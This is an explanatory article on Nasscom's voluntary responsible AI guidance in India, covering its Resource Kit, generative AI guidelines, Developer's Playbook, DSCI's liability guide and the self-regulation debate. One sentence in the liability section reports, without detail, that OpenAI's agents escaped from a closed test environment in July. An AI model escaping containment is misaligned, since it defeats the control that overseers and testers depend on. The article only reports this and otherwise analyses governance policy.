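# Nasscom's Responsible AI Hub and Generative AI Guidelines in India

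## Nasscom and how it came to write AI guidance

Nasscom, the National Association of Software and Service Companies, is the trade association of India's software and IT services industry. Since October 2022 it has run the Responsible AI Hub, a programme and web portal for guidance, training and policy work. Nasscom launched the Hub with a Resource Kit of governance tools, then published guidelines for generative AI in June 2023 and a playbook for developers in November 2024. No law requires companies to follow these documents. India has no general AI statute, and the government's India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 propose none at this stage.

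This arrangement is usually called voluntary self-regulation, in which an industry writes its own rules and companies may adopt or ignore them without legal penalty. Binding rules, by contrast, can be enforced. Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act), India's data protection law, a regulator can fine a company that mishandles personal data. A government advisory falls between the two. A ministry writes to companies and sets out what it expects of them. The letter creates no new offence, but the ministry administers the existing law, so a company that disregards the letter takes a risk. Nasscom has no such power over its members, so pressure to follow its guidance has to come from clients who ask for it in contracts, or from the fear that ministers will legislate if the industry does nothing.

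### The association and its members

Software entrepreneurs including Harish Mehta and Nandan Nilekani founded Nasscom in 1988, when the industry was tiny. According to Nasscom's *About us*, it had 397 members in 1995-96 and now has more than 3,000, and the industry's yearly revenue has grown from $50 million to $254 billion. Nasscom's members include start-ups, Indian outsourcing companies, multinationals and "global capability centres", the offices that foreign companies run in India for their own engineering and support work.

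Large firms earn most of the revenue of Nasscom's members. CIOL's *Profile Of NASSCOM*, written during Som Mittal's presidency, put the membership at over 1,200 companies with 95 per cent of the industry's revenue. A later profile from IIM Calcutta, a business school, gives over 3,000 members and 90 per cent. Membership more than doubled while the share of revenue hardly changed, which suggests most of the new members are small.

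Nasscom is a not-for-profit body, "funded by the industry" in CIOL's words, and its fees rise with a member's revenue. On its published scale, a start-up earning up to Rs 2 crore (20 million rupees) a year pays Rs 10,000. A company earning more than Rs 10,000 crore (100 billion rupees) pays Rs 60 lakh (6 million rupees), which is less than 0.006 per cent of its revenue. Banks, venture capital firms and management consultants can also join, for Rs 55,000.

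Nasscom offers its members market research, contacts and representation to the Indian government. In *Membership*, it invites companies to "influence policy" and promises to advocate for "business-friendly policies". An executive council of senior industry figures governs the association. The council has included executives of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and Wipro, and the India heads of Google, Microsoft, IBM and Intel. Several of these companies build the AI models and tools that Nasscom's guidance covers. Nasscom also set up the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), a non-profit body for data protection that has since worked on liability for AI. DSCI has its own governance, according to Nasscom's *What We Do*, but Nasscom members automatically qualify to join it.

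For most of its history, Nasscom lobbied over the conditions in which IT services companies work. Debjani Ghosh, its president from 2018 to 2024, described a typical case in a 2023 Deloitte interview, *Ignite your AI curiosity with Debjani Ghosh*. When the pandemic began, a regulation stood in the way of home working. Nasscom got the government to change it, and within ten days, by Ghosh's account, the industry had moved 90 per cent of its workforce home. Nasscom's work on AI was different because there were few rules to challenge and the government was still deciding what it wanted.

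### Government ties before the Hub

The Indian government made its first full statement on AI in June 2018, when its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, released a National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence under the slogan "AI for All". NITI Aayog made recommendations on research, skills, adoption and guidelines for responsible AI, and named health, education, agriculture, smart cities and mobility as fields where the state should lead.

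Ghosh claimed some of the credit for the slogan "AI for All". In the Deloitte interview, she said the IT minister had called a full-day meeting of industry leaders and academics while Nasscom was working with the government, and that everyone there agreed on the slogan before NITI Aayog wrote its paper. But she placed the meeting three to three and a half years before the interview, which would be 2019 at the earliest, months after the strategy came out. She may have misremembered the year.

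Ravi Shankar Prasad, then the IT minister, launched the National AI Portal, later known as INDIAai, on 30 May 2020, two years before Nasscom's Responsible AI Hub opened. Shashi Kant Pandey's *Shri Ravi Shankar Prasad Honorable Union Minister launches National AI Portal India* described the website as a joint product of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) and the IT industry, and as a single place for articles, case studies, research reports and news of start-ups and funding. According to DNA's *Centre launches national Artificial Intelligence Portal for AI related developments in India* (2020), Nasscom and the ministry's National e-Governance Division would run it together.

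NITI Aayog returned to responsible AI in 2021 with a two-part document. *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021), published in February, set out seven principles. It derived them from the Constitution and from Supreme Court rulings on "constitutional morality", the idea that constitutional values should override prevailing social attitudes.

| Principle | What NITI Aayog asks for |
|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Systems work as intended, with safeguards for the people they affect |
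| Equality | People in the same relevant circumstances get the same treatment |
| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | No qualified person loses an opportunity because of identity, including religion, caste, sex or place of birth |
| Privacy and security | Training data stays secure, and only authorised people have access |
| Transparency | Developers record how a system works and open it to outside audit as far as possible |
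| Accountability | Everyone involved in design, development and deployment answers for their actions |
| Positive human values | AI does not disturb social harmony |

These principles suit systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a welfare payment. NITI Aayog limited its study to "narrow AI", meaning systems built for one specific task, and drew most of its concerns from algorithmic decisions. Its staff mentioned deepfakes but did not have in mind chatbots that write essays and code on request, so Nasscom's 2023 generative AI guidelines needed a partly different starting point.

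The sequel, NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India* (2021), appeared in August and dealt with enforcement. It matters more for Nasscom's story because it recommended self-regulation, within limits, on behalf of a government body. NITI Aayog sorted AI uses by their potential for harm. Where a system could violate fundamental rights or was highly likely to cause harm, the government should consider closer scrutiny and make responsible practices mandatory. Where the danger was unclear, regulators should test the system in a sandbox, a controlled and monitored trial. For low-risk uses, self-regulation and awareness campaigns "may offer the best approach", though NITI Aayog added that self-regulation might need supporting structures for accountability, transparency and complaints before it would work.

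NITI Aayog also wanted responsible practices to be compulsory in public purchases of AI. It proposed a Council for Ethics and Technology, an independent advisory body that would include industry, civil society, lawyers and other experts. Citing the 2021 papers in support of a voluntary approach without mentioning these proposals gives an incomplete account of them. A company whose software screens job applicants could not easily claim to be in the low-risk group.

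It is hard to tell how much Nasscom shaped either paper. NITI Aayog's acknowledgements thank Google, Microsoft, the engineers' association IEEE and several academics, but not Nasscom. NITI Aayog also consulted the public, so Nasscom may have contributed that way. In the August paper, NITI Aayog used Nasscom's figures, including an estimate that data and AI could add $450-500 billion to India's economy by 2025. CeRAI, the responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, lists Nasscom's later governance framework and architect's guide beside the NITI Aayog papers. The documents share a subject, but NITI Aayog was advising the state on when to compel companies, while Nasscom cannot compel anyone.

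Alongside this policy work, Nasscom continued to run FutureSkills Prime with MeitY, which trains people in new technologies. In the Deloitte interview, Ghosh said FutureSkills had over a million users and hoped it would reach four million. Nasscom also runs Centres of Excellence with MeitY and state governments, and a GenAI Foundry for start-ups. Internationally, India took over the chair of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group, and hosted its summit in New Delhi in December 2023. India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Ghosh had looked forward to sharing India's experience at such forums.

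### Who speaks for Nasscom

Ghosh spent 21 years at Intel before joining Nasscom, and led it when the Hub and the generative AI guidelines came out. In the 2023 interview, she argued for acting before the law did, saying "You can't wait to be regulated to show you're trustworthy". She argued that companies had good practices in scattered pockets, and that Nasscom's contribution was to bring them together so that others would not repeat the same mistakes. Her argument does not rule out law, and in the same conversation she asked whether India was doing enough to regulate as a country and whether the industry was doing enough to regulate itself. She was also sceptical of ethics boards where chief executives took no responsibility for results, which is a fair warning about voluntary schemes in general.

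Rajesh Nambiar, whom Nasscom named as her successor in August 2024, has put more weight on growth and skills. In a speech in Thiruvananthapuram on 9 July 2026 about putting AI into school and university courses, he praised the state of Kerala for giving AI its own cabinet portfolio, saying "Policies have to be in place," according to IANS's *NASSCOM Pitches AI-Driven Overhaul of India’s Education System* (2026). Without that context, the remark sounds like a call for regulation. Nasscom's leaders often mean support for the industry when they speak of AI policy, so a reader has to check which kind of policy they are discussing.

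The president runs the association, while the chairperson comes from a member company. Since April 2026 the chairperson has been Srikanth Velamakanni, co-founder and group chief executive of Fractal, an AI and analytics company. He had served on the executive council for more than six years when he took over from Sindhu Gangadharan of SAP Labs India. Fractal's announcement, *Srikanth Velamakanni Appointed Chairperson of Nasscom* (2026), lists responsible AI "through industry-led standards" among the priorities for his term, after services, products, deep technology and skills. In an interview with the news agency PTI on the day of his appointment, published as Rediff's *Nasscom To Focus On AI Integration And Revenue Growth* (2026), he talked mainly about restoring revenue growth and persuading Indian companies to spend more on technology. Fractal sells AI to businesses, so he would gain from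 that spending. Even if he does nothing improper, there is a difficulty in having the strictness of Nasscom's guidance decided by people who run companies that would have to follow it.

### What members stand to gain, and the question of jobs

In June 2026, Nasscom estimated that Indian technology services companies earn $10-12 billion from AI services, according to the IANS news agency report *AI to expand, not reduce role of India's IT services sector* (Prokerala, 2026). That is less than a twentieth of even Nasscom's older $254 billion total for the industry, so AI is still a small part of members' combined business. Nasscom forecast that agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, could open up another $300-400 billion of spending for technology services companies worldwide by 2030. It also reported that about 85 per cent of providers have agentic platforms, but only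 about a quarter of companies have moved AI projects from pilot to production.

The same forecast lists AI governance as a source of demand, alongside cybersecurity and the modernisation of old software. Members would have to bear the cost of strict rules, but they can also sell clients the work of complying with them. The chance to sell this work gives them a reason to want some common standard, since a client who has never heard of AI governance will not pay for it.

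In November 2026 Nasscom also asked the government for money. Its recommendations for the 2027-28 budget, reported in Business Standard's *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme, ESOP tax relief in Budget 2027* (2026), include an AI Services Transformation and Innovation Scheme for an initial three years. The scheme would help companies develop and sell AI products built and operated from India, and would tie training to supervised work on real projects. MeitY, which leads on AI rules that might bind these companies, would design the funding with the finance ministry and industry. Nasscom also wants the tax incentive for hiring extra staff to apply to salaries of up to Rs 1 lakh (100,000 rupees) a month, up from Rs 25,000 now.

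According to Free Press Journal's *Nasscom Proposes 3-Year Government-Backed AI Scheme To Accelerate India's Tech Industry Growth*, Nasscom's reasoning is that companies must pay for retraining and new products before either earns anything, and that small firms struggle to release staff from client work. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with Nasscom's optimism in June, when it maintained that AI would strengthen the sector's role rather than diminish it.

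The sector could take on a larger role without adding jobs. The June figures cover revenue, platforms and training. They include more than 2 million professionals with AI skills, but training people does not in itself create jobs. Velamakanni told PTI that he expected companies to raise their revenue per employee. If revenue and revenue per employee both grow by 6 per cent, the number of employees does not change.

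Staff numbers at the large employers show no sign of the expansion that Nasscom predicts, though they are also poor evidence that AI destroys IT jobs. TCS, Infosys and Wipro together shed about 64,000 employees on net in the year to March 2024. Weak demand after the pandemic hiring boom probably explains much of that fall. In July 2025 TCS said it would cut around 12,000 more jobs, some 2 per cent of its workforce, but its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, blamed mismatched skills, not AI. The three companies are also only part of an industry that employs over 5 million people by Ghosh's count, and these figures are too old to capture the effect of the agents that companies deployed in 2026.

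## The 2022 Resource Kit and the 2023 generative AI guidelines

According to Gupta's *Industry body Nasscom launches responsible AI hub and resource kit*, Microsoft, IBM Research, Deloitte, TCS and Fractal Analytics helped Nasscom produce the Resource Kit, which it launched with the Responsible AI Hub in October 2022. Fractal's co-founder now chairs Nasscom. The three-hour launch drew more than 90 people in person and over 440 online, by Nasscom's count. The speakers came from companies, law firms, a policy institute, a university and the government, and none represented a consumer or civil rights group.

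Nasscom says on its *Responsible AI Hub* web page that it aims for the adoption of responsible AI "at scale". It wants to build companies' ability and commitment to use AI safely, and to support governments that adopt it. It also lists "guiding policy action" among the Hub's tasks, so the same programme advises companies and tries to shape the rules for them.

Abhishek Singh, then head of the government's National e-Governance Division, opened the Hub. According to OpenGov Asia, he said the biggest challenge in India was to align business interests with the principles of responsible AI. Sagar Shah of Fractal, who worked on the kit, told INDIAai that the United States and other countries would soon introduce AI bills that would affect Indian developers, and that the kit would help developers prepare for them. Fractal's contributors hoped that thousands of Indian companies would adopt the kit's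 practices within months.

### The governance framework

The kit is free and does not target any one sector. Its principles largely follow NITI Aayog's seven, with explainability and legal compliance added. The most important parts for a company are a governance framework for managers and a guide for engineers who build AI systems. INDIAai, the portal Nasscom runs with the IT ministry, hosts both.

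The framework includes a scoring method that managers can use to decide whether to continue an AI project, stop it or watch it closely. INDIAai's *Risk Identification and Assessment Tool* lists 43 risks in 11 categories, from biased training data to unclear contracts with suppliers. A company picks the risks that apply to its project and gives each a likelihood from 1 to 5, where 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent and 5 means more than 80 per cent. It then scores each risk's possible impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two numbers. In the sample scheme, 15 or more is high risk, 10 to 14 is medium and below 10 is low.

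If a bank sees a 15 per cent chance of a data leak that would do the worst damage on its scale, the likelihood is 1 and the impact is 5. The resulting score of 5 gives the leak the lowest priority, though most banks would want to treat it more seriously. The bank also scores how fast the damage would arrive and how poorly prepared it is, but these scores only change the size of bubbles on a chart, not the rating.

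A larger weakness is how the company measures impact. It takes the highest score on seven measures: revenue, gross margin, recurring revenue from contracts, growth, regulatory trouble, brand and information security. Security covers customers' data, but other harm to people counts only if it also harms the company. The list of risks includes AI that unfairly shuts people out of services, but a company that expected no fine, lost sales or bad press from this could honestly score the impact at 1. By contrast, NITI Aayog had proposed sorting AI uses by their danger to people's rights.

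A high score does not oblige the company to stop, since a high-risk system "should be either discarded and/or closely monitored". Each company sets its own impact scale. The thresholds apply to individual risks, and the tool has no rule for combining scores into a rating for the whole system.

### The Architect's Guide

INDIAai's *Responsible AI Architect's Guide* is more practical. It follows a system through seven stages, with work for the company at each.

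| Stage | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Envisioning and impact assessment | Record who could suffer harm and how badly; review privacy; delay the system or drop features if necessary |
| Data collection and processing | Collect the minimum; check for bias; record where the data came from and every change to it |
| Prototyping | Agree on measures of fairness, privacy and robustness; build a dashboard that flags breaches |
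| Testing | Test the system's behaviour, its fairness and its resistance to attack |
| Building for production | Run fairness and explanation tools whenever someone submits a new version |
| Deployment | Test under realistic load; open channels for complaints; document the intended uses |
| Monitoring | Watch for changes in the data; reassess after major updates; use internal or outside audits |

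At the first stage, the company looks for three kinds of unfairness. An "allocation harm" denies someone a job, a loan or another opportunity. A "quality-of-service harm" occurs when a product works worse for some people, as when a voice assistant misunderstands one accent. A "representation harm" spreads a demeaning stereotype. If the company cannot remove a harm completely, it should plan, before building the product, how people can seek redress.

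The advice on testing is unusually easy to follow. A team that has already tested a loan model for accuracy can rerun those tests on minority applicants alone. If the model does much worse, the training data may be the cause. The team can also change one detail of an application and see whether the decision changes. Leaving out a sensitive attribute is not enough to prevent bias, because a postal code can reveal an applicant's community.

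The guide uses loans to show that people need different explanations from the same system. A data scientist wants to know how the model behaves overall. A loan officer has to justify a single decision. The applicant mostly wants to know what would have led to approval, such as an income $10,000 higher, and doesn't need to understand the model to follow that explanation. This advice is useful for any system that makes important decisions about people.

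Microsoft and IBM developed most of the tools that the guide recommends. All 30 named contributors worked for Nasscom or one of its five partners, including seven from Microsoft and five from IBM. Many of the tools are free and open-source, so recommending them isn't necessarily a sales pitch, but the guide names no outside reviewer. On facial recognition, the contributors thought it important for the industry to hold back deployment and work with governments on regulating the risks, so they did not always argue against law.

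The case studies are weaker than the instructions. During the pandemic, Fractal and a drone manufacturer built a system that spotted breaches of social distancing in live video, for use by a public authority. Fractal blurred the people on screen, encrypted their identities and logged each time an official looked one up. Fractal itself judged that the project passed the "newspaper test", roughly whether a company would be comfortable reading about its conduct in the press. It described giving authorised officials access to the identities under the heading of "transparency". It did not mention telling the people in the video anything, and it gave no error rates.

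IBM's example is a large, unnamed American employer that used IBM software to look for bias in its hiring models. IBM reported that the employer now monitors and reduces bias, but gave no figures from before or after. Microsoft's example is Tay, a Twitter chatbot it released in 2016 that learned from its users. Within 24 hours, users had taught Tay to produce hate speech. Microsoft responded with better content filters and supervision of systems that learn automatically. Tay is the closest the case studies come to generative AI, which was about to become the main subject of public debate.

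### The generative AI guidelines of June 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, weeks after the kit came out. Nasscom published its GenAI Guidelines in the first week of June 2023, after consulting industry, academics and civil society. Law.asia's *Nasscom releases guidelines to define AI frameworks* quotes their definition of generative AI as technology that "can create artefacts such as image, text, audio, video" and mixed forms of content. The definition covers a customer chatbot and an image generator, but not a model that only scores loan applications.

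Haswani's *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines for Responsible Generative AI Practices* lists the harms that worried Nasscom: misinformation, intellectual property infringement, privacy breaches, bias, large-scale disruption of lives and livelihoods, environmental damage and cyberattacks. *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines For Generative AI*, a summary by the law firm Fox Mandal, adds plagiarism in academic research. Nasscom's references include the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and reports on Italy's ban of ChatGPT and on criminals' use of it.

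Frontline listed seven principles in the guidelines: a human-centric approach, transparency and explainability, accountability, privacy and data governance, fairness and equity, robustness and safety, and cooperation. Most of them were already in the kit. The new element was the division of duties among researchers, developers and users, all of whom should show reasonable caution, foresight, transparency and accountability. The table lists each group's more specific duties, drawn from several summaries of the guidelines.

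| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Follow privacy norms; disclose a project's goals, motives, methods, training data and tools; publish findings openly where possible |
| Developers | Assess risks and keep internal oversight throughout the system's life; disclose data and algorithm sources, capabilities and limits; follow data protection and intellectual property rules; audit for harmful bias; make outputs explainable; handle complaints |
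| Users | Obey the terms of service and rules for safe use; respect other people's rights; avoid spreading disinformation |

The summaries disagree about who holds some of the duties. Communications Today's *Nasscom releases guidelines for responsible AI use* assigns risk assessment and lifelong oversight to researchers and developers, while Fox Mandal mentions only developers. Business Standard's editorial extends internal oversight to users, which would be hard to apply literally, since someone who types questions into a chatbot cannot oversee its development. The editorial also assigns the disclosures about research projects to developers. Fox Mandal assigns them to researchers, which seems the more natural reading.

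The differences over disclosure have larger consequences. Business Standard wrote that publishing data and algorithm sources "should be mandatory", although the guidelines are voluntary. Haswani reported an exception for legitimate concerns about public safety. IT Voice's *Nasscom releases guidelines for responsible AI aimed at researchers, developers and users* describes a narrower exception, which requires developers to demonstrate the danger. Communications Today reported that developers should also publish other technical details that are "non-proprietary". If a developer may decide what is proprietary, it can withhold most of what an outsider would want to know. Nasscom was aware of the problem, since it cites a ZDNet article about OpenAI's decision to keep details of GPT-4 secret.

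Generative AI outputs are also harder to explain than those of the loan model in the Architect's Guide. A bank can change an applicant's income and see how the loan decision changes. A chatbot's answer depends on the whole conversation, and small changes of wording can alter it, so changing one input explains much less.

Frontline reported that Nasscom promised future editions to keep up with technology and law. Nasscom also promised guidance for particular uses and improvements to the kit. Its next publications show no sign of a second edition. *The State of Responsible AI in India 2023* (2023), a Nasscom survey published that December, took its benchmarks from the kit and the June guidelines. In November 2024, Nasscom (2024) continued the work in a separate document, the Developer's Playbook. A company that still relies on the 2023 text is using advice written before AI agents could browse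 the web and make purchases for their users.

### One chatbot, several roles

A bank in Chennai might license a language model from an American company, train it further on old customer conversations and put it on its website to answer questions about loans. The bank would be a user of the American model, so it would have to obey the supplier's terms. It would also be the developer of the chatbot, because it chose the purpose and added the data. If it studied new training methods it would be a researcher too, but most banks would not do this. The American company would remain the developer of the original model, and the bank's customers would be users of the chatbot.

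As a developer, the bank should assess the risks before launch and keep checking afterwards. The old conversations contain personal details, so it should remove any the chatbot does not need. Otherwise, someone might extract them by questioning the chatbot repeatedly, which the Architect's Guide calls an inference attack. The bank should also ask the chatbot the same questions in Tamil and English. If the Tamil answers are worse, that is a quality-of-service harm. The bank also needs staff who can correct a wrong answer when a customer complains.

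The bank would struggle with disclosure. It can describe the conversations it added, but it may know almost nothing about the original training data. The supplier could also change the model without warning and invalidate the bank's tests. The kit's list of risks covers part of this problem, including vague contracts, unclear responsibilities and weak security at suppliers. The bank's best protection is a contract that requires the supplier to document the model, give notice of changes and help investigate complaints. A large bank might get those terms, but a start-up buying the same model through a standard online agreement probably would not.

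### Nasscom's case for voluntary standards

Ashish Aggarwal, Nasscom's head of public policy, defended the guidelines in a July 2023 interview with Sourabh Lele of Business Standard. He pointed to how quickly companies were adopting generative AI, and described the guidelines as the "first industry-led initiative" to think about common standards for it. His argument is mainly about timing, since a trade association can publish advice in months, while a law takes years and may be out of date by the time it passes. That is a good reason to start with guidance, but not necessarily to keep it voluntary once the government has had time to act.

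Nasscom also saw the guidelines as a way to get companies to agree on their basic obligations, from which more detailed standards could follow. Anant Maheshwari, then chairperson of Nasscom and president of Microsoft India, said a strong governance framework would build trust, according to Communications Today. The IT ministry was sympathetic and was not pushing for immediate legislation. Its secretary, Alkesh Kumar Sharma, encouraged the industry to lead by example and govern itself, according to Haswani.

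MediaNama's *NASSCOM issues guidelines on research, development and use of Generative AI* (2023) accepted that the guidelines could help developers while India had no specific AI law, but asked how, "if at all", anyone would implement them. The guidelines were not an operational manual, but they partly addressed this by linking to the governance framework and the Architect's Guide, which set out many practical tasks for engineers. However, those documents dealt mainly with models that classify people or make predictions, and nobody outside a company would check whether it had followed them. Ten News' *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* reported that Nasscom was still asking for a move from high-level principles to practical implementation in June 2026, at a meeting it held with a United Nations human rights project.

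Anivar Aravind, a public interest technologist in Bengaluru, was friendlier. He told Frontline that it was a good step for the industry to write its own principles, but wanted more attention to how companies roll AI out, because India has limited data sets and a higher potential for bias. The Architect's Guide has many pages on biased data, but its examples are mostly about race, gender and skin colour. It never mentions caste, which NITI Aayog had named in its principle on discrimination a year earlier. An Indian company could test for every bias in the guide and still overlook caste bias, which matters most to many of its customers.

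## The 2024 Developer's Playbook and the evidence on adoption

*The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India* is a set of checklists for people who build AI systems. Nasscom wrote it with the law firm Anand and Anand and launched it in New Delhi on 29 November 2024. It omits the 2022 Resource Kit's numerical scores, so developers no longer have to guess the probability of a data leak, but it doesn't help them decide which risk to deal with first.

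The Playbook contains three guides, one each for discriminative models, generative models and applications. Discriminative models sort things into classes or predict outcomes, as a loan-scoring model does. Applications are finished software built on either kind of model. Each guide covers the same four stages of a system's life, lists the risks at each stage and gives "mitigation prompts", which are short instructions for reducing each risk. The guides list 40 risks in total, though many appear in all three in almost the same words. The table shows the guide for generative models.

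| Stage | Risks | Some of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | The model does not suit its purpose; nobody is clearly accountable | Identify who might benefit or suffer harm; settle who oversees the model |
| Collection, processing and usage of data | Privacy violations; biased, dangerous or illegal outputs; unauthorised use of data; security breaches | Establish a legal basis for using personal data; keep out child abuse material and information on making weapons |
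| Designing, development and testing | Misuse of other companies' models or code; weak security; lack of transparency | Attack the model to find its weaknesses; keep a "kill switch"; label outputs as AI-generated |
| Deployment, monitoring and maintenance | Uncontrolled release; malicious use | Release to a small group first; handle complaints; plan how to withdraw the model |

The guide for generative models does not list unexplainable outputs or uninterpretable models as risks, though the other guides do. In its 2023 guidelines, Nasscom had asked developers of generative AI to make outputs explainable. Under the guide for applications, a bank that builds a chatbot should still check whether it must explain the answers. The guide for generative models has no such check for the company that trained the underlying model, although that company knows far more about how the model works.

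Most prompts list what developers should check but not how to check it. For details, Nasscom links to outside tools, such as Meta's software for detecting harmful outputs, and to its own Architect's Guide for advice on biased data. The Playbook doesn't mention caste either. Nasscom wants developers to take account of local language and culture and to test for unfair treatment of different groups, but it leaves each developer to decide which groups.

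Nasscom consulted more widely than it had in 2022. In the Playbook, it thanks nearly 60 reviewers, including university researchers, a United Nations project leader and a researcher at the Centre for Internet and Society, a civil society group. Most of the others worked for companies. At the launch, Nasscom (2024) described the process as "rigorous review and validation", but the Playbook credits the reviewers only with "insights and feedback", which they could have given without approving the result.

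### Personal data in a generative model

Suppose a company wants to train a generative model on social media posts and old customer emails, some of which mention people's illnesses. Following Nasscom's prompts, the developer would first ask whether the data is "publicly available" under the DPDP Act. If it is, the Act does not apply, but the developer should still verify and record the source.

The exemption for publicly available personal data applies only if the person made the data public herself or someone else had a legal duty to publish it. A woman's own public post about her diabetes would probably qualify, but a friend's post about it would not, even if anyone could read it. A company that copies text from the web therefore can't assume that all of it is exempt. Nasscom points out that the Act doesn't define "publicly available", and advises developers to consult an expert.

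If the data is not exempt, the developer should ask whether the company's purpose is a "legitimate use", one of the purposes for which the Act does not require consent, such as responding to a medical emergency. Training a commercial model does not obviously fit any of them. A developer who relies on legitimate use should document the data for internal reviewers or outside auditors.

Otherwise, the company needs consent. It has to tell people what data it collects, how and why it collects it, how to withdraw consent, and how to complain to the company or to the Data Protection Board, which enforces the Act. If it later wants to train a different model on the same emails, it must ask for consent again.

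If a customer later withdraws her consent, Nasscom tells the developer to stop processing her data and erase it, unless another law requires the company to keep it. If erasure is "technically infeasible", the developer should register the constraints "for internal risk assessment and/or external audits".

The company can easily delete an email from its files, but removing the email's influence from a trained model is hard. Training adjusts a vast number of values in the model in response to all the data, and nobody can pick out the changes that came from one email. The company could retrain the model without it, but that would be very expensive. Researchers are also working on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular data without full retraining.

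The DPDP Act makes no exception for technical difficulty. Under section 8(7), a company must erase personal data when the person withdraws consent or as soon as it can reasonably assume that the data has served its purpose, whichever comes first, unless another law requires it to keep the data. A note in a risk register does not satisfy this duty. It might show the regulator that the company took the problem seriously, but it would also show that the company knew it had not erased the data.

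Nasscom insists elsewhere on compliance with the Act and does not say that recording the problem excuses the company, but a busy developer could easily mistake the note for the final step. The prompt would be better if it distinguished the stored emails, which the company can almost always delete, from the trained model, where deletion is hard. It could also say when a company should retrain or withdraw the model. The safest course is to remove or disguise personal details before training, as Nasscom also recommends. Companies had time to do this because the Act's main duties had not taken effect in November 2024.

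### Who is responsible when something goes wrong

Nasscom warns in the preface that developers should not treat any prompt as absolute. The prompts are not tailored to particular sectors, and some will not apply to everyone. A developer that releases an open-source model may be unable to monitor what others do with it. A developer of a general-purpose model may not foresee all its uses, so Nasscom accepts that the prompts on local language, culture and law may not apply. The allowance for general-purpose models is generous, since most Indian companies build on them.

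Nasscom also says that the Playbook is not an "accountability framework" for dividing responsibility between companies. The Playbook defines a developer as a natural person, so in effect it addresses individual engineers, who often lack the necessary authority. For example, an engineer can check whether the company has a complaints procedure, as Nasscom suggests, but usually can't set one up. Nasscom also says developers should make sure that contracts settle who does what, but it does not suggest how to divide the work.

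DSCI, the data security body that Nasscom set up, addressed this question on 30 October 2026 with a guide to liability for AI agents. According to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026), the guide is a "live discussion paper" that DSCI will update with comments from industry. It explains how existing law applies when several companies supply parts of a system that acts on its own, and it proposes no new standards. The question had become more urgent since July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment.

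DSCI mainly argues that liability should follow control. Business Standard's *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026) quotes its warning that a company that owns the infrastructure and controls an agent's decisions loses its "external liability shield". A bank that rents an agent as an online service may share liability with the supplier, but a bank that runs the agent on its own servers to keep customers' data safe will find it harder to blame anyone else for a wrong payment. DSCI rejects a simple choice between blaming the user company and blaming its suppliers. It also notes that AI can enter a company through browsers and ordinary office software, so a company might be liable for a system it did not know it had.

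Mondaq's *India's AI governance regime* gives this approach some support. It also describes a principle based on control, under which those who deploy AI answer for foreseeable harm through contract, consumer, data protection and other law. But existing law may not settle liability as neatly as DSCI hopes. *Governing AI Agents*, published by CeRAI at IIT Madras, lists liability as unresolved because no settled framework divides responsibility between the companies involved. Another paper, reported on by ThePrint, found that consumer law technically seems to cover everyone involved in supplying AI, but assumes that manufacturers, sellers and service providers can be told apart. A bank that retrains a supplier's model could be more than one of these. Until courts decide some cases, DSCI's guide is most useful as a list of questions to settle in contracts.

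### Official support and its limits

The government has endorsed Nasscom's work without giving it legal force. Abhishek Singh, who had opened the Responsible AI Hub in 2022, was a senior MeitY official and head of the IndiaAI Mission when he wrote the Playbook's foreword. In it, he called voluntary adherence to responsible AI principles critical and said it would prepare the industry for "evolving regulations". He did not promise that following the Playbook would give a company any protection from those regulations.

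Three weeks after the launch, a member of parliament asked whether the government was developing voluntary guidelines for AI and when it would publish them. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's written reply of 20 December, *Voluntary Guidelines and Ethical Standards for Organisations Involved in AI* (2024), deals mostly with government spending on computing, training and research, including a project at IIT Jodhpur on machine unlearning, which might eventually make erasure easier. At the end, the minister of state, Jitin Prasada, answered the question by saying that Nasscom and others in the industry were "working on voluntary guidelines". He gave no date and did not name the Playbook, so he may have meant a later document.

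Amlan Mohanty, a lawyer and research fellow at CeRAI, studied this reliance on self-regulation in a 2025 paper based on anonymous interviews with more than a dozen experts. He used to lead Google's public policy work in India and discloses that he advises organisations that could benefit from his findings. He found that government and industry broadly agreed that self-regulation has an important role, and most of those he consulted thought it should cover unlawful or harmful AI outputs. Civil society groups were more sceptical. Many accepted that voluntary rules could help, but only alongside binding ones. They doubted that companies would change harmful behaviour when nobody could hold them to account.

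The experts disagreed mostly about the scope of self-regulation. Some favored limiting it to low-risk uses, where mistakes do less damage. Others favored extending it to high-risk uses, partly because companies' reputations are more at risk there and regulators could watch the results before deciding whether to legislate. The experts also disagreed about whether voluntary rules should cover training data as well as outputs. Some companies feared that disclosing their data would reveal trade secrets, and some experts preferred to address copyright by amending the law.

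Officials also want companies to adapt global principles to India, where bias can follow caste, religion and language. Industry representatives replied that this is hard to do in many languages, and complained of "commitment fatigue" from too many voluntary schemes. These objections may help to explain why Nasscom's guidance on bias is so general, though a short list of groups to include in bias tests would be easy to write.

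Mohanty thinks self-regulation is unlikely to work without incentives, so he suggests making voluntary commitments a condition of government contracts or IndiaAI grants. He also recommends public transparency reports, outside certification and, where feasible, voluntary audits. Nasscom's prompts fall short of these recommendations. Nasscom advises developers to document problems found in testing for internal reviewers "and/or" external auditors, so a company could follow the advice without showing the results to any outsider.

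Audits came up again in June 2026, when Nasscom and the UN human rights office's B-Tech Project held a closed-door consultation in New Delhi with companies, officials, academics and civil society. Participants also discussed impact assessments and accessible ways to complain, the news agency IANS reported. The B-Tech Project wanted companies to carry out human rights due diligence throughout a system's life, under the UN's principles for business. Those principles start from harm to people, whereas the Resource Kit's scoring method counted most harm only if it also hurt the company. Such due diligence would be a more substantial change than another set of prompts, but the published account of the meeting includes no commitments by companies.

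### What the surveys found

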